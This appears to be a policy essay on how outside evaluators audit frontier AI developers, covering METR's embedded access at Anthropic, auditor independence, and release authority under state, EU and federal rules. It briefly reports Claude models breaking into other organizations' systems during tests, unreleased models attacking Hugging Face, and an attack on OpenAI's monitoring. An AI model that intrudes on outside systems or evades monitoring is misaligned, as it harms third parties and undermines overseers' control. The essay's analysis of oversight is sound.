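| Pilot review, October 2025 | Unredacted drafts, internal evidence, written answers, staff interviews | Review it before publication |
| Four-company pilot, early 2026 | Each company's most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning | Redact its own non-public information or quit silently, but not veto the public report |
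| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto or redact it (Anthropic did neither) |
| Automated-research assessment, November 2026 | A private version of the risk report and extensive internal data | Redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had |

The four-company pilot shows how dependence on access can affect a report even without payment. To keep good working relationships, METR let participants withdraw silently and objected to relatively few redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and few auditors are this frank about their compromises. But readers can't learn from the report which developer had the weakest controls.

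### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors have. It also supplied them with computers and office space, and it cannot veto the publication of their risk analyses, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

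Embedded evaluators don't have to guess which documents to request. At Lab X, they could look up the number of attempts per task, notice that a military version existed, and see whether the testing schedule had changed after a call from the sales team. They would also get to know the people they assess, and might come to share their views. Rotating the staff and giving METR colleagues outside the company the final say over conclusions would reduce that risk.

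The first results came three weeks later, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. This disagreement is more serious than a complaint about a survey, because thresholds are supposed to trigger action. Anthropic also sets the threshold, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to its threshold for automated AI research among recent policy changes.

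METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that a company can still control which evidence an outside evaluator publishes. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping rival developers. METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing, but outsiders can't fully check its reasoning.

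Giving an outside reviewer deep access can help uncover problems even before the reviewer reads anything. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which Claude might have reached the open internet, and identified three break-ins to other organizations' systems. In August, while gathering files for METR, Anthropic found transcripts that the search had missed, and they contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). All four happened during tests built by the same outside partner, because a misconfiguration connected Claude to the internet. Outside evaluators can therefore create risks too, and somebody needs to check their work.

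### Four levels of assurance

An evaluation can be called independent whether the evaluator spent a week testing a public model or months inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank audits by how little they rely on the company's own claims.

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice as of January 2026. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly reach conclusions about a particular system. The paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI.
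- AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a look at risks across the whole company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 continues in the same direction, with auditors taking fewer assumptions for granted and examining more of the company's systems and decisions. It isn't yet feasible.
- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter. It isn't feasible yet either, and the paper calls for research to make both of the top levels possible.

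On this scale, METR's 2025 pilot fits AAL-1. The October 2026 review had less access than the pilot, so the level hasn't risen steadily. The embedded arrangement looks closer to AAL-2, because METR can search for evidence instead of relying on what Anthropic selects. But it covers one company, and its first published assessment dealt with one kind of risk. No current arrangement would reliably expose a developer that set out to deceive its evaluator.

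*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes rules on independence. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties to developers, and people moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a friendly auditor. Limits on other paid work matter as well, since an auditor that also sells consulting to a developer has a second income to protect. US law bars accounting firms from selling many such services to the companies they audit. The paper also calls for urgent work on alternatives to the model in which the audited company pays its auditor.

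Several of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo and other organizations that could gain from a larger market for audits. This doesn't make the proposal wrong, but the people who want stricter audits, like the AI companies, have a financial interest in the outcome.

A more modest standard, AEF-1, comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations. It sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside assessments. Readers can use the assurance levels to judge how much confidence an audit deserves, while AEF-1 helps evaluators refuse jobs on bad terms. METR's *Careers* page lists AEF-1 among the standards METR has contributed to. A shared minimum makes it harder for a developer to replace a demanding evaluator with a more compliant one, but the developer can still turn to a firm outside the forum that accepts worse terms.

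### Promises that leave room to refuse

Developers' written commitments lag behind some of this practice. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI commits to third-party evaluation when it judges that a launch needs deeper testing and a suitable evaluator is available. Its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 says only that the company "may" seek outside input. The newer document didn't replace the older one, but a company that wanted to skip an outside test could cite the looser wording.

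OpenAI didn't become more closed in practice over the same period. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and the attack on OpenAI's monitoring both came out after May. The weaker language matters most when outside testing would be expensive. If Lab X's framework used the word "may", managers could skip the second round of tests to meet the renewal date without breaking a promise.

Anthropic's embedded arrangement gives METR more than OpenAI promises anyone in its documents, but it too began as the company's choice. Google took part in METR's four-company pilot. xAI didn't, and METR doesn't list it as a past partner, even though xAI sells to the Pentagon on terms much like the others'.

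### Does anyone test military uplift?

No private evaluator is publicly known to measure conventional military uplift. METR concentrates on loss of control, and Apollo on deception. Others test whether models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Cyber tests come closest, because armed forces also carry out cyberattacks, but they reveal little about how much a model would help with planning air strikes or choosing targets. Researchers have also run war games with public models to see how readily the models escalate a conflict, but this measures the models' judgment rather than how much they improve a user's performance.

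METR's pilot review examined nine routes to catastrophe, including a model sabotaging decisions inside a major government, and METR agreed that Opus 4 added little risk through that route. But a model that sabotages decisions is working against its users. A model that helps an air force find targets faster is doing what its users intend, so reviewers looking for sabotage would count it as a success.

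*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes broader audits, but they have a similar gap. They would cover intentional misuse, unintended behavior, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. An auditor could examine a targeting error as unintended behavior, but it is less clear which category would cover a model that made a lawful military customer much more lethal. A developer would have to add military uplift to the auditor's assignment, and neither its customer nor its sales team has much reason to ask for that.

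### The classified version

An evaluator without a security clearance could still do part of the evaluation. It could test the public model that the military version came from, read unclassified contract terms, and examine how the developer decides which safeguards to change. It could also work with retired officers and use public doctrine to build realistic planning tasks. If the public model gave volunteers a large advantage on these tasks, that would be an important warning about the military version.

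An outside evaluator who tested only the public model could not judge the finished military product. Those tests miss the effects of further training on military data and of connecting the model to classified maps, sensors or targeting software, which can matter even more than the training.

Besides a security clearance, the evaluator would need the government's permission to see a particular program, a secure place to work and a right to report to someone outside the sales relationship. The government would also worry about leaks. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Any organization holding test results for a military model would be a much more attractive target.

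Even a cleared evaluator might be able to publish only a sentence or two. At Anthropic, METR could at least tell readers that most of its best evidence was missing, but in a classified assessment, even the existence of the test might be secret. Public confidence would then depend almost entirely on the evaluator's reputation and on whether someone with authority read the full report.

### Are capability tests the right tests?

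Heidy Khlaaf, who criticized the companies' risk forecasts, also has a more basic objection. She and Sarah Myers West argue that AI companies have replaced established safety engineering with looser methods that use the same vocabulary. Defense and other safety-critical systems must meet assurance standards tied to an agreed level of acceptable risk. Engineers identify the ways a system could cause harm in a particular use, estimate how severe and how likely each one is, and show that the remaining risk is tolerable. A capability test shows that a model can do something, but not that it will do it reliably in combat.

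Arithmetic supports her point. A model that makes a dangerous mistake in 3% of missions would still have about a 5% chance of planning 100 independent missions without one (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). A hundred perfect results therefore can't rule out a failure rate of about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. To show by testing alone that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million missions without a dangerous mistake, and those missions would have to resemble real ones.

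Evaluators with more independence wouldn't answer this objection if they ran the same kind of test. They could confirm that Lab X's volunteers scored 57 without learning how often the model confuses a hospital with a barracks.

The reply is that capability tests and conventional safety assessments serve different purposes. A conventional assessment needs a defined use, but a developer has to decide whether to release a general-purpose model before anyone knows all its uses. Capability tests can also help identify risks of deliberate misuse, where the danger comes from the model working well. Developers' reports have also become more like the structured safety arguments of older industries. For example, Anthropic's August 2026 report divides its case on misalignment into numbered claims that a reviewer can challenge one at a time.

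This is a fair argument for basing general release on capability tests, but a weak one for a military version. The Pentagon knows roughly what it plans to do with the model, so someone can define the hazards and test for them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules and make them particularly strong for defense. A contract could require an evaluator to test the version the military will use, in the setting where it will be used, and to report how often the model fails as well as what it can do.

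## Do findings change when the examined company no longer picks and pays the evaluator?

METR takes no money from AI companies, but it can't examine a developer that won't give it access. In most other industries, examiners depend on the companies they examine for fees as well as access. The best evidence on how much being paid by the examined company changes an examiner's findings comes from a randomized experiment on factory pollution.

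### Why leniency pays without a bribe

Suppose Lab X hires a commercial evaluator for each new model, and the evaluator makes a profit of $200,000 per job. After each job, a lenient evaluator has a 90% chance of getting the next one and a strict evaluator has a 50% chance. If the chance of renewal is r and the relationship ends the first time Lab X goes elsewhere, the expected number of further jobs is

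r ÷ (1 − r).

The lenient evaluator can expect nine more jobs and the strict evaluator can expect one, so leniency is worth eight jobs, or $1.6 million. An evaluator that cares only about money will be lenient unless the expected cost of getting caught is higher than that. If the chance of getting caught is 2%, the penalty would have to exceed $80 million to deter leniency.

Lab X can end up with lenient evaluators even if it never asks for leniency and no evaluator plans it. If it rehires people whose work seemed reasonable, honest evaluators who tend to read ambiguous results mildly will stay in business, while equally honest but stricter ones will not.

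Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor who is paid the same fee whatever the result may still believe that future work or continued access depends on favorable findings.

When a company picks and pays its evaluator, the findings are biased toward whatever result the company wants. If Lab X wanted to impress the Pentagon, it would rehire the evaluator that found the most military uplift.

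### An experiment with 473 factories

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and report to the state regulator. On paper, audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its license for a false report.

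Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) infer in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that many auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

With the regulator's help, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the old system and randomly chose 233 for a new one, which made four changes:

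- The researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

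Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare reported pollution with independent measurements in both groups. The figures in the table follow from their regression estimates. A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
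| Readings within the legal limit, according to the colleges | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Gap | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Auditors' average reading compared with the colleges' | 0.30 standard deviations too low | 0.09 too low |

Auditors under the old system tended to choose numbers that wouldn't attract attention. They reported that 73% of plants had particle levels in boiler smoke between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. Under the new system, auditors still placed 39% of plants in that range, while the colleges found 14%, so the reform greatly reduced false reporting but did not end it.

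Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported differently depending on who had hired them. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show a plant within the limit under the new system. Because this comparison rules out a switch to more honest firms as the explanation, it is unusually direct evidence that a change in structure can reduce bias within the same firms.

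Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in wastewater, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and it shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped.

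The dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Better information changed what factories did where the regulator was ready to act on it, and the dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest report. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power more than 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for readings below one and a half times the limit.

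### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't show which change made auditors more truthful, because every plant in the new system got all the changes at once. Auditors may have become more truthful because plants couldn't dismiss them, because the fee now covered the work, or because they feared the repeat visits. With only 473 plants, the researchers couldn't test each change separately.

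Reported pollution under the new system had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system just as the accuracy bonus began. This suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers didn't randomize its timing, and something else may have changed between the two years. A recent repeat visit may also have made auditors more accurate at plants under the old system, though the evidence is tentative.

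Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still attract business, even with repeat visits. Without the visits, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. This reasoning is sensible, but the experiment didn't test it. An AI reform that copied only the central pool therefore couldn't be assumed to achieve the results seen in Gujarat.

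There might also be less bias to remove in AI evaluation. Gujarat's auditors were selling reports for less than the cost of the measurements, and nothing suggests that today's AI evaluators are nearly that bad.

### Bond ratings, car inspections and factory audits

Evidence from other industries comes from records rather than experiments, so it is weaker evidence of cause and effect. But it helps separate the influence of a company paying its evaluator from the influence of choosing it.

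Bond ratings from Standard & Poor's (S&P) rose when only the payer changed. S&P charged investors until July 1974, then began charging the companies that issue bonds, as its rival Moody's had done since 1970. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's before it switched, and the difference disappeared afterward. Using bonds issued from 1971 to 1978, they estimated that S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, enough to cut the interest on a bond by roughly a tenth of a percentage point. S&P raised its ratings only where the conflict of interest was greater, as with issuers that probably paid higher fees.

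The comparison with Moody's rules out a general improvement in bonds as the explanation, but it doesn't show which ratings were more accurate. S&P may have been too harsh when investors paid. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that raters working for investors lean toward ratings that suit their clients' positions, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, argues that charging issuers produces a less biased signal than the alternatives. Changing who pays can introduce a new bias, so it matters that Gujarat's assigned auditors had no client to please.

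New York State fixes the price of a car emissions test but lets drivers choose the garage, so its inspections isolate the effect of letting customers choose their evaluator. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and found that drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. A garage received at most $27 for a test, but service and repairs on a single car could bring in more than $2,200 a year.

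Each additional competitor within a fifth of a mile raised a garage's pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. About 7% of cars failed, so this increase means roughly one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead. Garages that tested only their own organization's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, showed no effect. The effect was concentrated among older cars, whose tests were easier to manipulate. New garages responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones.

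If developers keep choosing their own auditors, the New York results count against the popular remedy of adding more of them. Brundage and colleagues want a larger and more diverse pool of AI auditors, partly to avoid relying on a few. But a larger pool will also give developers more chances to find a lenient auditor, and newcomers without a reputation or regular clients will be under the most pressure to be lenient.

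Emissions data also suggest a way to detect manipulation. *Discretion and manipulation by experts* found that the number of test results drops abruptly at the legal threshold. When the state tightened its standards, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. A single AI evaluation score of 57 against a threshold of 60 does not prove manipulation, but a long run of scores just below their thresholds would deserve an investigation.

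Factory audits suggest a smaller effect from payment. Clothing and electronics brands use auditors to check whether suppliers follow rules on matters such as child labor and fire exits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one auditing company. It compared each factory with itself over time. Auditors recorded an average of 5.9 violations when the factory or its agent paid and 6.5 when the brand paid, a difference of 8%. They also recorded 4% fewer violations when someone on the team had audited the factory before.

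Short and colleagues had no repeat inspections, so they could count recorded violations but not missed ones. Interviews suggested that brands decided who would pay the auditor for reasons unrelated to a factory's conditions, which makes the comparison fairer. The effect may have been so much smaller than in Gujarat because the brands generally controlled the process, so a factory that disliked a report was less able to find a friendlier auditor.

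Better-trained teams also recorded more violations. A team whose best-trained member had taken seven more courses recorded about one more, a bigger difference than the one associated with who paid. An independent but unskilled evaluator could therefore make a developer's assessment worse.

### Who could pay for AI evaluations?

Philanthropists and the developers themselves currently fund most AI evaluation. In an appendix, Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers and suggest that insurers and regulators deserve particular attention. They recommend none of these funding arrangements because there is so little evidence, but they want progress toward an alternative by the end of 2026. The last column of the table is an inference about how each arrangement would work for military uplift.

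| Who pays | What the payer wants | Problem for military uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropists | Usually, a well-informed public | Donors may favor evaluators who share their view of AI's dangers |
| The developer | A report that helps its business | It can reward whichever answer helps it keep the contract |
| Insurers | An accurate estimate of the losses they cover | Policies commonly exclude war, so harm on a battlefield costs them little |
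| A pool run by a regulator | Reliable information for enforcement | The regulator belongs to the government that buys the model |
| Business customers | A product that is safe for them to use | The customer for a military version is the military |
| An industry-wide levy | Depends on who runs the fund | If the developers run it, they still choose their examiners, only collectively |

A levy administered by an independent body looks the most promising for military uplift, because developers would pay it whatever the evaluator found and the fund would have no stake in the contract. The levy could also be small. At their third-quarter 2026 rates, Anthropic and OpenAI together take in about $107 billion a year, so a 0.1% levy on that revenue would raise about $107 million a year, more than the $71 million in commitments from METR's recent fundraising drive.

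Changing who pays isn't enough if Lab X can still pick its evaluator, because the evaluator would get money from the fund only when Lab X chose it. A cap on how much an evaluator earns from any one developer would help a little. Regulators of other kinds of auditing often use a benchmark of 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. But an evaluator that divided its time equally among five frontier developers would depend on each for 20% of its fees, and Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher cap.

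### Drawing lots among a few evaluators

None of the payment models in that appendix includes Gujarat's other major change, the random assignment of auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more wanted to take part than the researchers could use. Far fewer organizations evaluate AI. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier models. These organizations also specialize, so an assigning body could not send Apollo, which studies deception, to judge whether a model helps with pathogens. For conventional military uplift, it would first have to recruit a pool of evaluators.

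Once a pool existed, the body could keep a list of qualified teams for each kind of risk, remove those with a conflict of interest and choose among the rest by lot. Suppose six teams qualify to test Lab X's planning model, but two have staff who recently worked at Lab X and another is busy. That leaves three teams in the draw. Even if Lab X has a favorite among them, a lenient report can't improve that team's chances in the next draw. In the earlier example, the renewal probability r would be the same for lenient and strict evaluators, and the $1.6 million advantage would disappear.

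If three teams are too few, the body could assign individuals instead of organizations, with a lead reviewer from one group and specialists from others. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar compromise on conflicts of interest. Lead auditors would hold no shares in the developer they audit, but its recent employees could do narrow technical tasks as subcontractors.

Drawing a new team for every model would waste much of what the previous team had learned. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to understand a client, and an evaluator embedded in a developer surely needs that time. But in the factory data, returning auditors recorded fewer violations, which is a reason to limit how long assignments last. Two-year terms, with half the team changing each year, would be a reasonable starting point.

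Lab X could still reward a friendly team through access, for example by giving it fast answers and generous use of the model while leaving another team waiting for weeks. The assigning body would therefore need to set the same terms of access for whichever team is drawn. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason. If Lab X blocked a second round of planning tasks, for example, the evaluator could assume that the model would have crossed the threshold.

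Classified work would weaken the lottery, because the customer grants the security clearances that evaluators would need to enter it.

### Rechecking a judgment that has no instrument behind it

A second team could check an auditor in Gujarat by sampling the same chimney a few days later, but no instrument measures whether an air-strike plan is good enough to count as a success. Lab X's score of 57 depends on how its testers chose the tasks, how many attempts they allowed and how they graded the plans, and each needs a separate check.

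Grading is the easiest to repeat. Lab X could keep all 100 plans and have a second team grade them without seeing the original marks. Suppose the two teams disagree about 15 plans. If the disagreements were random, they would split roughly evenly. But suppose the second team passes 13 plans that the first team failed, and fails only two that it passed. The score then becomes

57 + 13 − 2 = 68,

which is above the threshold of 60. Random disagreement would produce a split at least this lopsided only about 0.7% of the time, so the two teams are almost certainly applying different standards. This doesn't reveal whose standard is right, but a panel of experienced planners could settle it by grading just the 15 disputed plans.

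Repeating the test itself is harder. Checking 20% of readings worked in Gujarat because the researchers could average the results over many plants. If a second team repeated only 20 of Lab X's 100 tasks, its score would have a margin of error of about 22 points either way. The team would have to repeat the whole test, preferably with more attempts per task, since the number of attempts was the weakest part of the first team's work.

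An assigning body could also test evaluators on cases where it already knows the answer. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. For AI, the body could secretly include plans in which retired officers had deliberately planted serious errors. It could also give the evaluator two versions of a model, one secretly trained to be better at planning, and see whether the evaluator noticed. Neither method requires knowing the model's true uplift.

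Planted cases would also give the body a sound basis for paying evaluators for accuracy. Gujarat's auditors earned more when their reports matched a physical measurement. If evaluators earned more for matching a second team's opinion, both teams would have a reason to give the answer they expected from the other, usually the conventional one. A bonus for catching planted errors would avoid this problem.

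The second team should also have nothing to gain from the first team's failure or goodwill. In Gujarat, the colleges that repeated the readings held a different class of license and never audited those plants. University researchers and retired officers could likewise repeat tests of military uplift, provided they took no work from developers.

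## Who could block a release when the government is also the customer?

If a second evaluator repeated Lab X's planning test and reported 68 instead of 57, Lab X could still release the model. To prevent that, someone needs binding authority, meaning the legal or contractual power to stop a release or require changes. OpenAI's board committee has this power inside the company. The obvious candidate outside the company is the federal government, but it also wants to buy the model.

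### Four strengths of authority

Suppose an outside evaluator thinks Lab X's model has crossed the threshold. What happens next depends on how much authority the evaluator's view carries.

- Advice: Lab X hears the evaluator's view and may ignore it. Apollo's advice to Anthropic in 2025 not to release an early Claude Opus 4 had this status.
- A published opinion: Lab X may go ahead, but first it has to explain in public why it disagrees.
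- A required certificate: Lab X can't release the model until an approved evaluator certifies that it meets a standard. If one evaluator refuses, Lab X may look for another.
- A government veto: an official can forbid the release whatever the evaluators concluded.

The evaluator's independence matters more as its power over a release grows. Lab X can ignore a biased adviser, but a biased official with a veto could approve a dangerous model or block a safe one.

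### What state and European laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most of its duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarize their assessment of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators were involved. They can report that no outside evaluators were involved, so the law doesn't require even outside advice. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in about that much every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

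SB 53 also does not cover most military use. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes help with making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but not help with planning conventional air strikes. The definition excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. The act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so a secrecy clause in Lab X's Pentagon contract could override a disclosure that California requires.

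New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban, brought the act close to California's law, and created a state office to receive the companies' reports. Neither state can hold up a release under these laws.

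The European Union's AI Act is stronger, and requires developers of the most capable models to test them and reduce serious risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in full and xAI signed in part, explains how to comply. Signatories promise to bring in independent external evaluators unless the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they have searched and can't find anyone qualified. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to run its own evaluations, fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, and demand that it restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission can therefore veto a model, but would normally do so after release.

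The EU AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems that serve exclusively military, defense or national security purposes. It still covers a public chatbot that soldiers happen to use, but not a version built only for an army, which is the version most likely to provide military uplift.

In October 2026, OpenAI wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, in support of annual independent audits. Such audits would go beyond the company's own May 2026 framework, under which it "may" seek outside input. But developers release new models every few months, so an annual audit would often come after the decision it was meant to inform. Annual audits are better suited to checking whether a company follows its own procedures.

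### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have made three major proposals that would let the federal government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who tests | Conditions for release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model |
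| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organizations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The model meets government standards, and the Commerce Secretary doesn't block it |

The MONITOR Act differs most from the others in what happens if the regulator does nothing. A backlog at an understaffed office delays a release that needs approval, but allows it to go ahead if the government has to step in to stop it.

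The SAFE AI Act would reach furthest into a company, because evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. Testing before internal use could cover unreleased models like those that attacked Hugging Face. The draft has one Republican backer, Maloy, so its sponsors call it bipartisan in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not begin for 18 months.

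Support for a single national rule has shifted quickly. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have set uniform standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has not signed on to the revised bill. A separate bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026)).

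Any of these proposals would have to specify whether delivering a custom model to the Pentagon counts as a release. If it does, the Commerce Secretary could block a purchase that the Defense Secretary wants, and the president they both serve would probably settle the dispute.

### Approval without a licensing law

The federal government has already held up releases without any of these bills. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. Tech Policy Press notes that the text rules out the "FDA for AI" that some officials had earlier spoken of.

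Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline for everyone. On June 26 the department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies use Mythos again. The same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers the administration had approved, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). OpenAI said it didn't want this to become the long-term default. It got approval for a broad launch in July.

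In *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied that the White House approves releases. But two critiques, the liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), describe the arrangement as licensing in practice. Companies will take the government's requests seriously after seeing a rival lose two products.

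The courts may not be much of a check. Just Security argues that judges would quickly stop a compulsory permit scheme with no statute behind it. But export controls rest on a statute, and a developer that agrees to a request has no order to challenge.

It is hard to tell how well officials have used this power. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert, reviewed an analysis of Fable and found no risks that other public models don't share. Fable also stayed offline after officials had partly cleared Mythos, even though Mythos is more powerful. Officials may have been judging the users as much as the models, since Fable was meant for the general public and Mythos went only to selected defenders. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that officials finished a fuller testing framework in August but had not published it by mid-October. Without seeing the framework, outsiders can't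 check decisions against it.

This secrecy is a particular problem when the government is a customer. The Pentagon was in a legal fight with Anthropic when the Commerce Department acted against the company's models. Nobody has shown that the dispute influenced the order, which had a plausible security reason. But without published criteria or a written decision, Anthropic couldn't prove any influence, and the government can't easily rule it out.

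The administration has also asked companies to hire their own examiners. SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. This is the auditee-pays model, with the same incentives toward leniency seen among Gujarat's factories. Emil Michael, a vice chair of the White House task force behind the pledges, became the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering in 2025. The CDAO, which signed the four 2025 agreements, moved under his office that August. Nothing indicates that he will influence the choice of auditors, but his position means that an official from the customer agency helps lead the task force.

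### The government's testers

Military uplift is hard to judge without classified knowledge, and the people who have that knowledge mostly work for the buyer. The federal bodies that could do the testing have different conflicts of interest.

The Commerce Department's testing center is the most civilian of them. It was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests models under voluntary agreements and can't block a release. It doesn't buy weapons, but its department exists partly to promote American industry. It is also weak. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it has a $10 million annual budget and no permanent director, and that it has stopped publishing its findings. METR's recent fundraising drive raised commitments of about seven times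 the center's annual budget.

The center has also moved closer to the president. Former officials said the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan to transfer three senior officials there. Supporters of the move expect it to bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that the White House could soften the center's findings to please the industry. The White House could also soften them to please the Pentagon, or make them harsher on a company it disfavors.

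The National Security Agency (NSA) has far more technical skill, but it is part of the Defense Department. Under Executive Order 14409, several agencies develop a classified test of models' hacking ability, and the NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director both helps set the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The order concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model could be excellent at planning air strikes without being covered.

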